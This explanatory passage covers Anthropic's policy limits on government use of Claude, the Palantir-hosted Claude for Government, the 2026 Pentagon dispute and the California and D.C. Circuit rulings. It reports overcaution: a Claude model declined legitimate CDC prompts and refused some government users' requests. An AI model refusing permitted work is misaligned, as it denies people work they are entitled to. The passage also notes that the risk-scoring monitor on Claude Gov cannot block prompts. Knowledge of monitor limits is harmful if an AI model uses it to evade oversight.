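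An intelligence analyst might want Claude to search foreign officers' intercepted messages for signs of an attack. The public policy forbids this because the officers have not consented to being monitored. The 2024 exceptions were meant for this kind of work, so an agency whose contract includes them could go ahead if the law authorized the analysis. The analyst would probably need a classified system instead of Claude for Government, since intercepted messages are usually classified.

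The policy also forbids a federal investigator from using Claude to reconstruct a named suspect's movements from phone records, even with a warrant for those records. It bans tracking without consent and specifically mentions monitoring in law enforcement investigations. The foreign intelligence exceptions would not cover an ordinary domestic case. A suspected foreign saboteur would be a harder case, because Anthropic listed identifying sabotage campaigns among the permitted uses. The investigator could still use Claude to research the law on phone records.

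Anthropic's current usage policy clearly forbids a military officer from using Claude to rank targets for an air strike, and Anthropic said in 2024 that its intelligence exceptions left the restrictions on using weapons in place. A separate defense contract could still allow some of this work. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, which cover much less than the public policy bans. This suggests that Anthropic had already accepted some military uses that it forbids to ordinary customers, but it is not evidence that agencies using Claude for Government have the same permission.

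## Criticism of the deal and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's government work has drawn criticism from two opposing sides. Some critics say a company founded to make AI safe should not supply the military and intelligence agencies, especially through Palantir. Trump administration officials say Anthropic's usage limits keep agencies from doing lawful work. Agencies get Claude for national security work through Palantir's software and other partners' platforms, and most of the argument is about that work, not FedStart. But the dispute that followed in 2026 also cut some civilian employees off from Claude for Government, the application that Palantir hosts.

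### Working with Palantir and the military

One early critic of the November 2024 partnership pointed out that armed forces were already using AI to generate and analyze targets faster than people could. The critic also suspected that Palantir's technology let police shift the blame for racist policing onto software. The critic accepted that most agencies would probably use Claude for routine requests, but argued that Anthropic could not guarantee this with a written policy, especially on Amazon hardware that it did not control. In the critic's view, Anthropic had reduced AI safety to preventing accidents and was ignoring the harm that customers might intend.

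Anthropic responds that democracies need advanced AI to defend themselves, but that a few uses should be off limits because they would damage democracy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that military decisions belong to the Defense Department, not private companies, but that in some cases AI "can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

This is a reason to sell to a democratic government, but it doesn't explain the choice of Palantir or how Anthropic would know what its customers were doing. The critic was largely right on the second point. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic's limits on defense work exist only in contracts. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the department uses Claude. Its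 Claude Gov models for national security customers include a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic can't read prompts in Claude for Government either, but the stakes are lower because the application handles only unclassified work. The objection to Palantir itself applies to both channels. Anthropic pays Palantir for hosting, so even an agency that uses Claude only to summarize public comments may bring Palantir revenue.

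Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, later filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon in the Washington appeals court. The court received 15 outside briefs for Anthropic, including this one, and one for the government. The groups were opposing a government penalty, so their brief is not evidence that they approve of Anthropic's work with Palantir.

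### Exceptions made in private

Because Anthropic doesn't have to publish its government exceptions, outsiders have mostly had to trust its description of what agencies may do. More became public in the 2026 litigation, where the California court said that by January 2026 the rules for defense work on partner platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

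When Anthropic announced exceptions in June 2024, it said its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied. Anthropic may not consider an authorized military operation malicious, but someone who had read only that announcement could easily have concluded that the Pentagon was not allowed to use Claude for cyberattacks.

In Anthropic's defense, its rules for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic later gave up a lot of business to keep these two bans, which is good evidence that there were exceptions it would not make.

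The Pentagon also objected to Anthropic's discretion. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage rules. But if Michael's account is accurate, a commander might have needed the company's permission in the middle of an operation.

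All of this evidence concerns the defense channel. It is unclear whether any agency has an exception for Claude for Government.

### Complaints that the limits are too strict

In September 2025, Semafor reported that the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement felt constrained by Anthropic's policy. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, an administration official complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement does its job. An Anthropic representative replied that the company had built Claude Gov for the intelligence community, where it was widely available. The reply did not address the complaint, which was about how the agencies were allowed to use Claude.

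The officials had reason to call the limits broad, since the ban on tracking applies even with a warrant. Gizmodo was less sympathetic, noting that law enforcement had carried out surveillance without warrants before and arguing that Anthropic was protecting itself legally as well as taking an ethical position.

Anthropic made the related argument to the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is a strong argument for restricting the analysis of data on millions of people, but a weaker one for restricting the analysis of one suspect's phone records when an investigator has a warrant for them.

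The complaints did not single out FedStart, but a federal investigator would have had the same problem with Claude for Government.

According to the court record, Claude also refused legitimate government work unrelated to surveillance. In 2025, a commercial Claude model declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. This supports the complaint that safeguards designed for the public can obstruct an agency with a good reason for its requests, but it also shows that Anthropic could fix such a problem without giving up all its limits.

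### The break with the Pentagon

The Defense Department had been using Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. It had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

In the fall, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

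Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, given how serious a mistake could be. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended when used for surveillance. Besides these technical objections, Anthropic said that removing the limits would contradict its values. The officials who accused it of making moral judgments were so far partly right, though a supplier may turn down work for moral reasons.

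A conversation with Palantir made the dispute worse. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had created doubt about whether the company would disable its software.

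Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. The California court noted that the official record does not show what the executive was worried about, and that Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use. Its ruling quotes no account from Palantir. The episode is evidence of distrust between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it is not evidence that Anthropic interfered with an operation.

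On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase it out.

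Hegseth went further that afternoon, announcing that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Palantir is a defense contractor, so the order, taken literally, would have ended its hosting of Claude on FedStart, even for civilian agencies.

### The California ruling

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, US District Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on most claims.

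The designation in Lin's case relied on a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law covered only covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Once a Claude model is running on a defense system, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and a new version must pass the department's tests before it replaces the old one.

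By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic.

Lin concluded that the government was retaliating for protected speech. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had not called the usage limits a security risk in the two years they had been in place. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

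She also found that the government had penalized Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond or properly considering milder measures. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Anthropic had offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review it. That court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation therefore remained in force even after Lin's injunction.

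On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling rests on a 2018 act with broader wording than the law at issue in the California case. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function, and does not mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition does not require a bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

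Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and the majority noted that Claude had declined requests from government users more than once. The majority did not consider Anthropic's evidence that it had no remote off switch decisive, because the company shapes each new version and the department would eventually need to upgrade. The majority also accepted that cutting all ties was reasonable, since the alternative was to investigate every use of Claude by every major contractor.

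On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that Anthropic's later chance to respond was enough. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

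The majority is right that a model can fail to do what a commander needs without anyone sabotaging it. Claude's training could make it refuse a lawful order even if Anthropic never touched the system again, but so could the training of any model with built-in limits. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason for caution about all such models, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic alone should be excluded.

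Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

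CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares some of her concern. Its article *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The rulings apply different definitions of a supply chain risk, so they do not directly contradict each other on its meaning. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' disagreement over free speech is harder to reconcile, because both were explaining the same decision by the same officials.

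Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

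### What happened to Claude for Government

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of the president's order. The table shows some of their actions and whether the California court found that the agency had issued a final order or only taken an interim step.

| Agency | Action in February or March 2026 | Court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude for Government until it received further guidance | Interim |
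| Health and Human Services | Said it would disable enterprise Claude | Interim |
| NASA | Ended at least some access to Anthropic's services | Interim |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies | Final |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | Final |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic | Final |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked Claude | Final |
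| Homeland Security | Told staff to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls | Final |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused to authorize a Claude model | Final |

Veterans Affairs is the clearest case of an agency suspending the FedStart product. Other agencies may also have been using Claude for Government, but most of their notices mentioned only Claude or Anthropic's products in general.

Lin's March injunction lifted the president's order but did not require any agency to resume using Anthropic's products. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by about April, according to news reports in the court record. GSA later renewed its discount deal with Anthropic. It is unclear whether Veterans Affairs restored Claude for Government.

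Anthropic uses February as the baseline for the eightfold rise in weekly users of Claude for Government. The president's order came on 27 February, so the baseline probably predates most of the cutoffs. If so, the increase is more than a recovery from them.

Claude for Government also still runs on FedStart. It is unclear whether Palantir interrupted the service between Hegseth's order and the March injunction. Veterans Affairs had to suspend access itself on 3 March, which suggests that the application was still running then.

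The government soon took legal positions that allowed Palantir to continue. The Justice Department told the California court that defense contractors could still use Claude for other work, including work for other federal agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Justice Department later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

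The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld does affect Palantir's classified work for the Pentagon, because it covers Claude in the department's own systems even when a contractor supplies it. In March, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors. The order should have led Palantir to remove Claude from the software it provides to the military, but it is unclear whether Palantir finished doing so.

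The status of the July 2025 agreement is also unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

The designation also limits what FedStart can deliver. Even if Claude for Government gained the IL5 approval it lacks, the Pentagon could not adopt it while the exclusion stands.
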